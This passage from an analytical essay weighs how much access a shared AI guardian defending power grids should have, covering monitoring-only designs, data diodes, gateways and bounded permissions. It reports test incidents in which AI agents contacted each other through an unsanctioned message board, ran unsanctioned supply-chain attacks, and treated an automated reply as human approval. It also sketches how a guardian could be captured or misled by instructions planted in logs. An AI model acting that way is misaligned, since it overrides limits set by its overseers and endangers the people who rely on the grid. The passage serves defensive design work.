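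A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that they did not need to stop the test. These people knew the technology well and still underestimated what the warning meant, so a control-room engineer supervising a guardian AI may not do any better.

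The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given models access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, and agents then acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers linked all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence.

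AISI then looked for the same behaviour in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely in simulation. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. It wanted to see whether Astra would try to plant malicious code in outside software projects that were not part of the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so, though on a smaller set of tests.

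AISI also tried clearer instructions in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling Astra plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that no human had written the message.

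Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which seriously weakens the result. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI disagrees about the overall trend. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across the company's own tests, taken together. Both findings may be correct, since AISI measured one type of violation in scenarios designed to provoke it.

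None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often a guardian would misbehave, because a guardian would have its safeguards switched on and its instructions would be about defence. The change in Astra's behaviour after AISI clarified the rules is more informative. Clear limits prevented most of the attacks but not all, and a guardian on a live grid will sometimes face situations its instructions don't cover. If it asks for permission overnight and gets an automatic reply, it could make the same mistake as Astra.

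Guardians may also need much of the skill that makes these agents dangerous, because a defender has to recognise the routes an attacker could take. In December 2026 AISI tested models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that this doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. Still, a guardian with such abilities might get past restrictions that exist only in software.

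In POWER, Leo Simonovich, head of industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, advises infrastructure operators to treat the agents' escapes from their test environments as near misses. He is concerned with agents that attack from outside, but his advice applies at least as well to an agent the operator has installed, because that agent would start inside the network with valid passwords.

### What a shared guardian does to the odds

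The example of the 100 grid operators can show how these dangers compare with the attacks a guardian prevents. All the figures are invented. Suppose each operator has a 1 percent chance of a crippling attack in a given year, independently of the others. A shared guardian with deep access would stop 90 percent of these attacks. It also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once, through error, capture or unwanted action, and taking down all 100 grids.

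Without the guardian, the operators can expect to lose one grid a year (100 × 1%). With it, successful attacks bring down 0.1 grids a year on average (100 × 0.1%), and failures of the guardian add another 0.1 (0.1% × 100), for a total of 0.2. The guardian prevents four-fifths of the expected losses. But the chance of losing all 100 grids in the same year rises from practically zero (0.01¹⁰⁰) to 1 in 1,000.

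Whether the guardian is worth having depends on how much worse it is to lose every grid at once. An operator whose grid has gone down can usually restart it with power from a neighbour and borrow repair crews. If every grid is down, the operators have to start from the few power stations that can restart without outside power, while phones and fuel pumps stop working. On these figures, the guardian is worth having unless losing all 100 grids together is more than 900 times as bad as losing one (0.1 + 0.001 × 900 = 1), or nine times as bad per operator. A short blackout probably wouldn't be that bad, but one lasting several weeks might be.

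The calculation also depends heavily on the guardian's assumed 0.1 percent yearly chance of failing everywhere. If that chance were above 0.9 percent, the operators would lose more grids on average with the guardian than without it. Experience can't establish a rate as low as 0.1 percent, because even 30 years without a failure would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 10 percent a year. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without a failure, and every major update makes the earlier record less relevant. CrowdStrike's sensor failed after about 11 years on the market. One failure isn't enough to calculate a rate, but it gives no reason to assume a rate of one in a thousand.

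### If one attacker strikes everyone

Supporters of deep access can reasonably reply that the calculation treats attacks as independent, whereas a hostile AI could run many copies of itself and attack all the operators at once. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of one such attack, and that it succeeds everywhere unless the guardian stops it. Without a guardian, the operators face a 1 percent chance of total loss each year. A guardian that stops 90 percent of these attacks reduces this to 0.1 percent, and its own failures add 0.1 percent, for a total of about 0.2 percent.

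| Threat (invented figures) | Measure | No guardian | Shared guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks, 1% a year on each operator | Grids lost per year, on average | 1 | about 0.2 |
| Separate attacks, 1% a year on each operator | Yearly chance of losing all 100 | practically zero | about 0.1% |
| One attack on all 100, 1% a year | Grids lost per year, on average | 1 | about 0.2 |
| One attack on all 100, 1% a year | Yearly chance of losing all 100 | 1% | about 0.2% |

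Against this attacker the guardian is better on both measures, and it would reduce the chance of total loss as long as it stopped more than a tenth of the attacks. The reply depends much more on how likely the attack is than on how effective the guardian is. If a successful attack on everyone has less than about a 0.11 percent chance each year, the guardian's own failures outweigh the attacks it prevents.

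Nobody has good evidence for that probability. AISI's December test involved a single simulated network, while the 100 operators have different equipment, staff and passwords. An attacker would have to overcome most of that variety to bring them all down. A shared guardian with deep access could make that unnecessary. An AI too weak to defeat 100 separate networks might still be able to capture the guardian and use its access to bring down all 100.

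The reply is therefore strongest if hostile AI becomes capable enough to take down every operator anyway, because the operators would then have little to lose by sharing a defender. It is weaker against the attackers that utilities face now, who have disrupted individual companies or regions.

### Several guardians instead of one

The operators could also try to avoid a single point of failure by using several guardians from different builders. The Foresight Institute proposes something similar for its hypothetical worldwide defences, which it calls "active shields". Each part of a shield would monitor the others, and if one part turned hostile, the rest could gather enough force to stop it.

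The simplest version divides the operators among four guardians, with 25 operators each. If each guardian has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year, the average number of grids lost is the same as with one guardian. But if the guardians fail independently, the chance that all four fail in the same year falls to one in a trillion (0.001⁴).

Reliability engineers often account for failures that aren't independent with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. If a tenth of the guardians' failures had a cause that affected all four, the chance of losing every grid would be about 1 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001). That is a tenth of the chance with a single guardian, but a hundred million times the chance we calculated by assuming independence. Almost all the remaining risk comes from whatever the guardians share, so adding a fifth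 or sixth guardian of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Another version gives every operator three guardians and requires two of them to agree before acting. This would help prevent mistakes. The shared guardian imagined earlier wrongly acted on ten of the 10,000 suspicious events it examined each year. If three such guardians erred independently, two would agree on a mistake about once in 33 years. But if a tenth of each guardian's mistakes had a common cause, they would make about one mistake together each year. The operators would also need a device to count the votes, which would itself be a shared component that an attacker could capture.

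The Triton case partly supports this idea. Comparing the controller's three processors revealed the attack, but that was because the intruders' code failed the check. All three ran the same program, which protects well against a broken chip but much less well against an intruder who can load the same malicious code onto all three.

Separate teams can produce similar faults even when they never speak to each other. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were mostly very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures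 were independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult.

AI guardians could easily share much more than a specification. Thapa and colleagues count training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers, hardware and update channels as parts of the AI supply chain. Four companies might sell guardians that all use the same underlying model, and a trick that worked on one would then probably work on the others. Even if the four used different models, a fault at a shared cloud provider could stop them all at once.

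Mutual suspicion may also be hard to maintain between AI agents. The roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they had made contact through an unsanctioned message board. Those agents were working on the same evaluation and had no instructions to police each other, so the comparison is loose. Still, the incident suggests that operators should not assume guardians will stay separate just because they were designed to, especially if they are copies of the same model.

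If three guardians each have deep access to every grid, an intruder has three possible targets and needs to capture only one. The other two help only if they can stop the captured guardian before it opens the breakers. A guardian with the power to shut down the others could do that, but an intruder who captured that guardian could use it to shut down the others first.

Dividing the operators among several guardians is the better use of diversity, since a captured guardian can then reach only some of the grids. To get most of the benefit, operators would need guardians with different underlying models, hosting and update dates. Different update dates are easy to arrange and would limit the spread of an error like CrowdStrike's. Different models are harder to arrange because only a handful of companies train the most capable ones, and an operator who picks a less capable model for independence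 may get a guardian that stops fewer attacks.

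## Watching without the power to act

The main attraction of monitoring-only access is that a guardian with no way to send commands can't open a breaker, however badly its software fails and whoever controls it. The 100 operators can inspect the equipment to check that it only carries data outwards, whereas nobody could verify how rarely a shared guardian with deep access would fail.

In return, the operators have to accept some successful attacks that a guardian with more access would have stopped. Suppose staff can stop 60 percent of attacks using a monitoring-only guardian's warnings, while a guardian with deep access stops 90 percent. On the earlier invented figures, the operators lose an average of 0.4 grids a year instead of 0.2, but they avoid the 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that the guardian itself takes down all 100. Monitoring-only access is the better choice if losing all the grids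 together is more than 300 times as bad as losing one (0.1 + 0.001 × 300 = 0.4), or more than three times as bad per grid. That seems quite possible for a blackout in which no region can lend its neighbours power or repair crews.

### How data gets out without opening a way in

The operator first has to copy the network traffic without disturbing it. One way is to use a passive tap, a small device in the network cable. On a fibre-optic line, it may be just a splitter that diverts part of the light into a second fibre, so it needs no power and has no network address that an intruder could contact. Another way is port mirroring, in which a network switch sends a duplicate of its traffic to a spare socket. Mirroring is cheaper, but a busy switch may drop some of the copies, and an intruder who takes over the switch can turn mirroring off. Some older switches can't mirror traffic at all, and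 the engineering firm Black & Veatch advises utilities in its *CIP 015 Compliance Guide* to plan to replace them where necessary.

The copy then passes through a data diode. In a typical diode, the side facing the control network has a light source but no detector, the other side has a detector but no light source, and a single fibre joins them. No software setting can make the detector emit light. A firewall, by contrast, blocks traffic with rules that somebody can get wrong or change.

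Most network software relies on confirmation that each part of a message has arrived, but no confirmation can come back through a diode. A computer on the sending side therefore collects the data, provides the confirmations itself and passes the data across. A second computer on the far side restores the original format. Because the sending computer can't confirm that anything arrived, it may number the messages and send them more than once. The receiving computer can't request a repeat if it detects a gap.

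The data passes through the diode into a staging buffer, a server that stores it, checks its format and logs who reads it. The guardian runs on separate computers and reads from the buffer. Its warnings go to a screen or a phone. An engineer who agrees with a warning responds from the control room, using equipment that is not connected to the guardian.

This arrangement would greatly limit the damage from the software failures described earlier. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's would crash the guardian's own computers but leave the control room running. An infected update like the one from SolarWinds would let intruders learn a great deal about the grid, possibly including passwords in the copied traffic, but it wouldn't give them a route to the equipment. A diode protects only the path it sits on, though, so they might still reach the equipment through a vendor's remote connection or a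 technician's laptop.

### What governments advise

The most detailed official advice on this is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) published with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The agencies prefer designs that push data, or only summaries of it, out of the control network without giving the AI persistent access inwards. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, so that the AI system does not become a lasting attack path into operational technology.

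The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and to install failsafes that switch any AI-run process back to conventional automation or manual operation. They are especially wary of language models because these can invent plausible but false information, and they say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

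All this favours monitoring-only access but doesn't rule out the alternatives. The guidance is voluntary, and it allows for AI that updates control logic if owners add safety thresholds and points where a person can intervene. It also lists autonomous defence as a possible use of AI on business networks. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that helped to write the guidance, summarises the main recommendation as pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" (NSA, 2025). The agencies report no trial comparing guardians with different degrees of access, so their advice is expert judgement.

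CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an attacker who steals operational data gathered in one place can use it to plan more precise physical damage, and that network diagrams and equipment settings remain valuable for years. A diode can't remove this danger. A guardian shared by 100 operators might hold all of this data for 100 grids. Exporting only summaries reduces the danger but gives the guardian less to analyse.

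### The North American monitoring rule

Many North American grid companies will soon have to monitor the inside of their networks, whether or not they want a guardian AI. *CIP-015-1*, a mandatory reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires them to collect data on connections, devices and communications inside their protected networks, have a way to detect anomalies, and evaluate them to decide what to do next. They must also keep the data on an anomaly until they have dealt with it, and protect the monitoring data from deletion or tampering. The standard covers the control systems most important to the grid, and those of medium importance that can be reached from outside over a network.

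The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard in June 2025. According to FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the earlier rules focused on keeping intruders out at the edge of the network. This left a gap where a company trusted vendors or staff with authorised access, because an attacker who got past the edge could move between devices unnoticed. FERC also thought the new standard was too narrow, and ordered NERC to add the systems that control electronic and physical access, such as firewalls and badge-reader servers, even when these sit outside the protected network.

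NERC did this in a second version, CIP-015-2, which FERC approved on 10 August 2026. According to Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2*, the first version becomes enforceable on 1 October 2028, starting with control centres. The second replaces it a year later and takes full effect in October 2031. Substations and power stations come after control centres, partly because installing the equipment there may require planned outages.

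CIP-015-1 makes companies install most of what a monitoring-only guardian would need, though it doesn't require AI, a data diode or an automatic response. An operator that has installed taps to comply could send the same copies of network traffic through a diode to the guardian.

### What an anomaly detector learns

Software that looks for known attack patterns can miss new kinds of attack. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning what normal operation looks like and reporting whatever departs from it. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has developed such a detector for power grids using a type of neural network called an autoencoder.

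An autoencoder compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. If engineers train it only on normal data, it becomes good at rebuilding normal data and remains poor at rebuilding anything else. The detector raises an alarm when

*reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖ ≥ threshold*

where x is the set of readings at one moment, x̂ is the network's attempt to rebuild them, and ‖x − x̂‖ measures how far apart the two are. Nobody has to supply examples of attacks.

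*Cyber-Physical Data Fusion & Threat Detection with LSTM-Based Autoencoders in the Grid*, by Fragkos, Blakely and colleagues at Sandia, describes a test of this on an emulated grid with nine main junctions. The neural network received 111 kinds of reading. Physical instruments reported voltage, current and frequency about 30 times a second, while relays in three substations reported every second how long messages took and how often the equipment had to resend them. In the test, a generator and a line failed. An attacker then blocked communication with a substation, so the substation never received the command to disconnect some customers and stabilise the rest of the grid.

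The error stayed between 5 and 9 on normal data and rose to between 30 and 50 once the trouble began. With a threshold of 9, the detector classified every moment correctly, taking less than 0.8 seconds for each. A version using only network data was 96.19 percent accurate, and one using only physical data was 98 percent accurate.

Perfect accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the wide gap between 9 and 30 made this attack easy to see. It was also the only scenario tested, and Fragkos and colleagues left stealthier attacks, such as falsified readings, for later work. It is uncertain how much the detector gains from combining the two kinds of data. Blakely, Fragkos and colleagues found in a separate comparison at Sandia that physical data alone gave nearly the same results as both kinds together, probably in part because there were many more physical readings.

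The team has since put the detector on inexpensive single-board computers, tested these against a simulated grid and then connected them at a working solar farm in New Mexico, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence*. It gives no detection rates from the solar farm, so the best numbers still come from emulation.

In Sandia's design, devices on the same network pool their data and alerts, but different companies exchange only results and alerts. If the 100 operators did the same, their guardian could compare anomalies across companies without holding anyone's network diagrams, although it would have less evidence for working out what an anomaly was.

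### Results from 2026

More demanding tests have given worse results. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on real traffic in a protocol that control centres use to communicate with substations. They divided the traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows, 637 of which contained attacks. The detector received only message headers, which show who is communicating, how often and with what type of message.

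The detector was set to raise a false alarm on 2.4 percent of normal windows. It caught 87 to 98 percent of attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, depending on the type of attack, but only 11 to 35 percent of those that changed the values inside otherwise ordinary messages. A better model wouldn't have solved this, because the headers don't contain the values. With 720 two-minute windows in a day, a 2.4 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 17 false alarms a day from a single stream of traffic.

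Hoque and colleagues also show how easily a test can overstate a detector's performance. On another dataset, they first mixed all the recordings at random before splitting them into training and test data, so the training data contained near-copies of many test cases. The detector scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. When they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data, as real use would require, the average score fell to 0.88, and to 0.80 in the strictest version. Anyone buying a guardian should ask which kind of test produced the seller's figures.

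*RESILAGENT* (2026) tested an attack detector on a simulated grid with 14 junctions and found that combining physical and network data helped somewhat. Given a randomly chosen attack and a randomly chosen normal moment, the detector rated the attack as more suspicious about 81 percent of the time with physical data alone, 68 percent with network data alone and 84 percent with both. The network signal was artificial, so the size of the gain may differ on a real grid.

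### A hundred false alarms a day

Even an excellent detector can overwhelm its users with false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the guardian examines a million events a day at one operator and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of them. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If the operator faces one real attack that year and the guardian raises one alarm about it, the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 36,501, or about 0.003 percent.

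If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 100 of them take almost 17 hours. Staff would probably start closing alarms without reading them and might close the real one too. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to compare a system's false alarms with the number of true ones they can expect. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error.

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. The US Energy Department credits the tool it is funding with 95 percent accuracy. If that meant the tool misjudged 5 percent of ordinary events, it would raise 50,000 false alarms for every million. Software that never raised an alarm would be right about almost every event but would miss every attack.

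A second, independent check can greatly reduce false alarms. If the guardian alerts the operator only when another source agrees, and that source wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, the operator gets one false alarm a day instead of 100. But if each source catches 90 percent of attacks, only 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) will trigger an alert. Both sources may also be wrong at the same time, since a storm can disturb both the voltage and the communications.

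A guardian AI could also investigate the alarms itself. It might read the logs behind all 100, match most of them to scheduled maintenance and pass two or three to an engineer with an explanation. This would probably be its biggest improvement on a conventional detector. However, if it wrongly dismisses the real attack, nobody hears about it. Checking five dismissed alarms at random each day would have only a 1 in 20 chance of catching the real one. Planting harmless test attacks would give the operators a better idea of what the guardian misses, unless it could recognise the tests.

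A false alarm from a monitoring-only AI wastes just ten minutes of an engineer's time, but an AI that cut a connection at every false alarm would interrupt the operator's work 100 times a day.

### When the data is false, encrypted or missing

An intruder who controls the sensors, or the messages that carry their readings, can make the grid look healthy to the guardian. Control centres already run a standard check for bad data, which estimates the state of the grid from all the readings and looks for any that don't fit. In simulation, Hoque and colleagues found that false readings designed to be consistent with one another passed this check and also got past detectors that used network data, physical data or both.

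A different check did better by comparing the estimated state of the grid with the patterns that usually occur as demand rises and falls. On a simulated grid with 118 junctions, it caught 48 percent of the slowest falsifications and all of the others. A check that looked for unexpected changes over time caught only 14 percent of the slowest. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who coordinated false readings at several places could still imitate a normal pattern.

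It is more reliable to measure the same thing twice, with equipment that the intruder can't reach through the same network. An operator could fit a separate current sensor to an important line and connect it to a recorder through its own wiring. Neighbouring operators already have something similar, because a power line between two regions usually has a meter at each end. If one company's meter shows 200 megawatts leaving and the other's shows 350 arriving, at least one reading is wrong. A shared guardian could compare the two readings continuously, and an intruder would have to falsify readings at both companies to fool it.

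Encryption creates a milder version of the problem. It protects messages from forgery and eavesdropping, but it also hides the values inside them from a guardian that reads copied traffic. The operator can instead export the decrypted readings from the control-room server. The guardian then depends on that server to report them accurately, which is another reason to have separate sensors.

Many sites have no data to export. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46 percent of the industrial environments it assessed. Dragos sells monitoring, and its customers may not be typical, but if the 100 operators resembled them, more than half would have little data to send the guardian. CIP-015-1 will narrow this gap slowly but won't close it, because it leaves out the systems that NERC ranks as having the least impact. A technician can find dormant malicious code in a relay by visiting the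 substation and comparing the relay's program with a clean copy, but won't do so every day.

Deep access helps little with these gaps. A guardian that controlled the breakers would still have no data where there are no sensors, and it could do much more harm if it acted on false readings. The one real benefit of deep access here is that the guardian could check which program a relay is running.

### Harm through advice

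A guardian that only monitors can still do harm through the people who act on its warnings, like the grid assistant that somebody had fed corrupted documents. Even without tampering, it might mistake a calibration error for an attack and recommend that staff disconnect a healthy substation. A diode doesn't stop an attacker from misleading or taking control of the guardian, because harmful material can travel in the permitted direction. An intruder on the control network could write text into a log that a language model would take as an instruction to ignore certain events.

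A shared guardian makes this worse because it can give all 100 control rooms the same bad advice at once. If 30 of them followed a recommendation to disconnect a major line, they could cause a serious blackout even though the guardian operated no breakers itself. Deep access would still be more dangerous, because the guardian could then disconnect all 100 lines within seconds. People take longer to act, some refuse, and an engineer who sees a neighbouring grid in trouble can phone before doing the same.

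Operators would follow bad advice much less often if they had to confirm it with a second source before any action that could cut off power. If the second source exposed nine in ten false warnings, about three control rooms would follow the recommendation instead of 30. The second source must be independent of the guardian, as a separate sensor or a technician at the substation would be. Another AI reading the same staging buffer would receive the same false data. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and even their own senses.

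It also helps to ask the guardian for evidence rather than orders. An engineer can check a claim like "This relay received a command that no operator sent" against the control room's records, but an order like "Open this breaker now" gives the engineer much less to check. A few simple alarms should go straight to the control room so that the guardian can't suppress every warning. Those alarms bring back some of the false positives that the guardian was supposed to filter out, but a few are worth tolerating.

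An AI's errors may be hardest to catch when it is nearly always right. If 999 of its last 1,000 recommendations were correct, an engineer at the end of a night shift may see little reason to check the next one. A rule requiring checks helps only if managers enforce it even when checking seems pointless. Staff who rarely work without the AI may also lose the skill to judge its advice.

These precautions would be much weaker against a hypothetical superintelligent guardian. It might understand the grid so much better than its operators that they couldn't evaluate its evidence, and it might be skilled at persuading them. Removing its ability to send commands would still slow it down and give people a chance to refuse. But it would be unwise to count on them refusing for long if its advice had kept the power on for years.

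### The time it takes people to act

The other serious weakness of monitoring-only access is delay. In the earlier example, the engineer had 13 minutes to decide on a response and needed 20. A good monitoring-only guardian could speed up that decision by collecting the relevant logs and explaining them. If the engineer then needed only ten minutes, the response would come in time.

Checking for bad advice uses up the time saved. If confirming the warning with a second source takes another five minutes, the decision takes 15 and the response comes too late. The operators can avoid some of this delay by checking less when a mistake would do less harm. An engineer might disconnect a vendor's remote session on the guardian's warning alone, because reconnecting it is easy, but would need confirmation before opening a breaker.

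People have time for every check when attackers are as slow as Sandworm. Better explanations and more staff on duty can gain some time against faster attackers, but an automatic system has to cut the connection when the attackers are the fastest.

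## Giving the guardian a few limited powers

Supporters of bounded access accept that some defensive actions have to be automatic, but argue that very few do. They would let the guardian take only the actions that can't wait, such as cutting the link to the control network, and leave the rest to people.

### The protective relay as a model

Power grids have used automatic devices with narrow powers for about a century. A protective relay measures the current on a line and opens a circuit breaker if the current stays too high for too long. One standard rule for the delay is

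*t = M × 0.14 / ((I / Iₛ)^0.02 − 1)*

where t is the delay in seconds, I is the measured current, Iₛ is the level above which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier that engineers choose. With M set to 0.1, the relay waits one second if the current is twice Iₛ, but only 0.3 seconds if it is ten times Iₛ. The breaker then usually opens within a tenth of a second.

A relay can act this quickly because it only has to apply a rule that engineers fixed in advance to a few local measurements. It operates one breaker or a small group of them, so a faulty relay may black out a neighbourhood but can't open breakers in the next region. If a relay fails to act, another one further upstream normally trips a fraction of a second later.

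A guardian needs broader information and more judgement to recognise an intrusion than a relay needs to recognise a short circuit, but its actions can be just as narrow. It could analyse traffic from the whole network and have only the power to close a connection.

### The limits and what enforces them

Clear instructions didn't prevent every attack by GPT-6 Astra, so the operators need to enforce the guardian's limits from outside. For example, they can put a small, separate computer, called a gateway, between the guardian and the equipment. When the guardian sends a request such as "close connection 14", the gateway checks it against fixed rules and either carries it out or refuses.

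| Limit | Effect | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The guardian can use only the containment actions on a list | The gateway refuses every other request |
| Local scope | One request affects one site | Each site has its own gateway and passwords |
| Rate limit | The guardian can act only so often | A counter in the gateway |
| Automatic expiry | Each action ends after a set time | A timer in the gateway |
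| Reversibility | Staff can undo every action quickly | Engineers test the undo step before they list an action |
| Human approval | Larger actions wait for a person | The gateway requires a digital signature from an engineer's hardware key |
| Hardware interlock | Some operations are impossible, whatever the software does | A key switch, or the absence of a cable |

Some of these limits only work together. If a cut expires after 30 minutes but there is no rate limit, a hostile guardian can request a new one every half hour. Human approval needs a signature that the guardian can't produce. In AISI's tests, Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission, and a gateway that accepted a typed "yes" might do the same. Staff can leave a key switch in the wrong position, as they did in the Triton case, so an interlock should set off an alarm when it is open.

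Government agencies recommend many of these controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises owners to restrict agents to an approved list of tools, limit their use of resources and make their actions reversible. It says that designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. It also recommends checking permissions at each request, because an attacker can exploit one that was granted at start-up and never reviewed.

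They give the example of an AI agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. A gateway whose list allowed patching but not deleting logs would have refused the second request.

However, the same agencies say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They were writing about IT, where mistakes tend to do less physical harm than in OT. Cutting a substation's link to its control room is not a low-risk task, so supporters of bounded access can't claim that the agencies endorse their approach, though they can still use the agencies' controls.

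CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, deals directly with control networks. "Zero trust" means continually checking each user and device, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside. CISA advises owners to decide in advance when and where to disconnect systems and who is authorised to do it. Giving a guardian limited powers would extend this idea by authorising a machine in advance, which CISA doesn't propose.

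CISA also warns that isolating OT can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. Security staff should work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. In some cases CISA suggests starting with "soft segmentation" at a carefully chosen point in the network. It wants owners to define blocking powers carefully so that blocking doesn't interfere with operators' work. This suggests engineers should write a separate permission list for each site, since a link that one substation can lose for a day may be vital at another.

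### How long containment takes

In an August 2026 survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Thapa and colleagues recommend bounded deployment as the default for high-risk or irreversible actions on infrastructure. As they define it, bounded deployment includes narrow permissions, tools that the AI can reach only through an intermediary, isolation, human approval and a way to undo the AI's actions.

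They also propose judging defences by "detection-to-containment latency", the time from the start of an incident to its effective containment. It includes the time to detect the problem, check the alert, interpret it, refer it to the right person, approve a response, carry it out and confirm that it worked. Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy or running time, and a detector can do well on both even if the rest of the process takes half an hour.

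The earlier comparison between an engineer and a guardian left out the final confirmation step. If confirmation takes three minutes (an invented figure), the engineer's total rises from 23 to 26 minutes and the guardian's from about three to about six. The guardian still finishes well before the 16-minute deadline. But if the check shows that the intruder has a second route in, the first cut hasn't contained the intruder, and the guardian needs another permitted action that can close that route.

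### One substation

Suppose one of the 100 operators writes a permission list for a substation that supplies up to 120 megawatts through six lines. The substation has a main data link to the control room and a slower backup radio link. All these figures are invented.

| The guardian may | Limit |
|---|---|
| End a vendor's remote session and refuse new ones | 4 hours |
| Block a network address | 5 addresses at once, 1 hour each, and never the control room or a relay |
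| Disconnect the engineering workstation | 2 hours, once in any 24 |
| Cut the main link to the control room | 30 minutes, once in any 24 hours |

Anything longer or more frequent needs an engineer's signature. The operator chose 30 minutes for the main link because the on-call engineer needs about 20 to understand an alert and take over. The guardian has no connection to the backup radio and can't operate breakers, change relay settings, reprogram controllers or alter the gateway.

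If the guardian turned hostile and used every permission at once, the vendor would lose access for four hours and the engineering workstation would lose it for two, so some repairs would have to wait. The control room would lose the main link for half an hour and have to use the radio. The relays would keep protecting the lines because they are wired directly to the breakers. None of the permitted actions opens a breaker, so on an ordinary day customers wouldn't notice.

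A hostile guardian would wait for a bad day, though, such as one when a storm was cutting off lines and the backup radio had failed. If the radio is out of service 1 percent of the time, the guardian has three or four days a year to choose from. Suppose a relay correctly disconnects a damaged line that carries 20 megawatts. Operators would normally reroute the supply within five minutes, but the guardian's cut makes customers wait up to 30 minutes longer. The extra loss is at most 10 megawatt-hours (20 MW × 0.5 h). If all six lines failed at once, the extra loss would be at most 60 megawatt-hours (120 MW × 0.5 h).

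The 60 megawatt-hour figure also applies if an accomplice inside the substation causes the blackout by opening every breaker and the guardian delays the response by half an hour. But the figure covers only lost supply. An accomplice who used the half hour to disable relays and overload a transformer could do damage that takes months to repair, and the permission list wouldn't prevent this because it restricts only the guardian's own actions.

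With deep access, the guardian could cut off supply without a storm or an accomplice. It could open all six lines, change the relay settings and corrupt the controllers. If technicians needed two days to restore supply, customers would lose up to 5,760 megawatt-hours (120 megawatts × 48 hours), or 96 times as much.

### Simplex and run-time assurance

A fixed 30-minute limit is rather crude, because the substation might manage without its control room for hours on a cool night, while even ten minutes could be too long on a hot afternoon. Engineers could adjust the limit to the state of the equipment with Simplex, a design the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

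A Simplex system has two controllers. The complex one performs better, but only the other is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A small decision program lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still bring the system back to safety, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the general approach. Its normal flight-control software was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

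At the substation, the guardian is the complex part. Suppose a transformer must stay below 105°C and heats up by at most 0.5°C a minute, and operators can relieve it within 15 minutes once they have their link back. A simple program checks the temperature every minute and lets the guardian's cut continue only while

*temperature + heating rate × (time between checks + time to recover) < limit*

With these figures, the program has to restore the link at 97°C (105 − 0.5 × 16). If the transformer is at 80°C when the guardian cuts the link, it can't reach 97°C for at least 34 minutes, so the link can safely stay cut for the full half hour. If the transformer is at 94°C, the program may have to restore the link after six minutes. The guardian can't prevent this, and the program doesn't need any information about cyberattacks.

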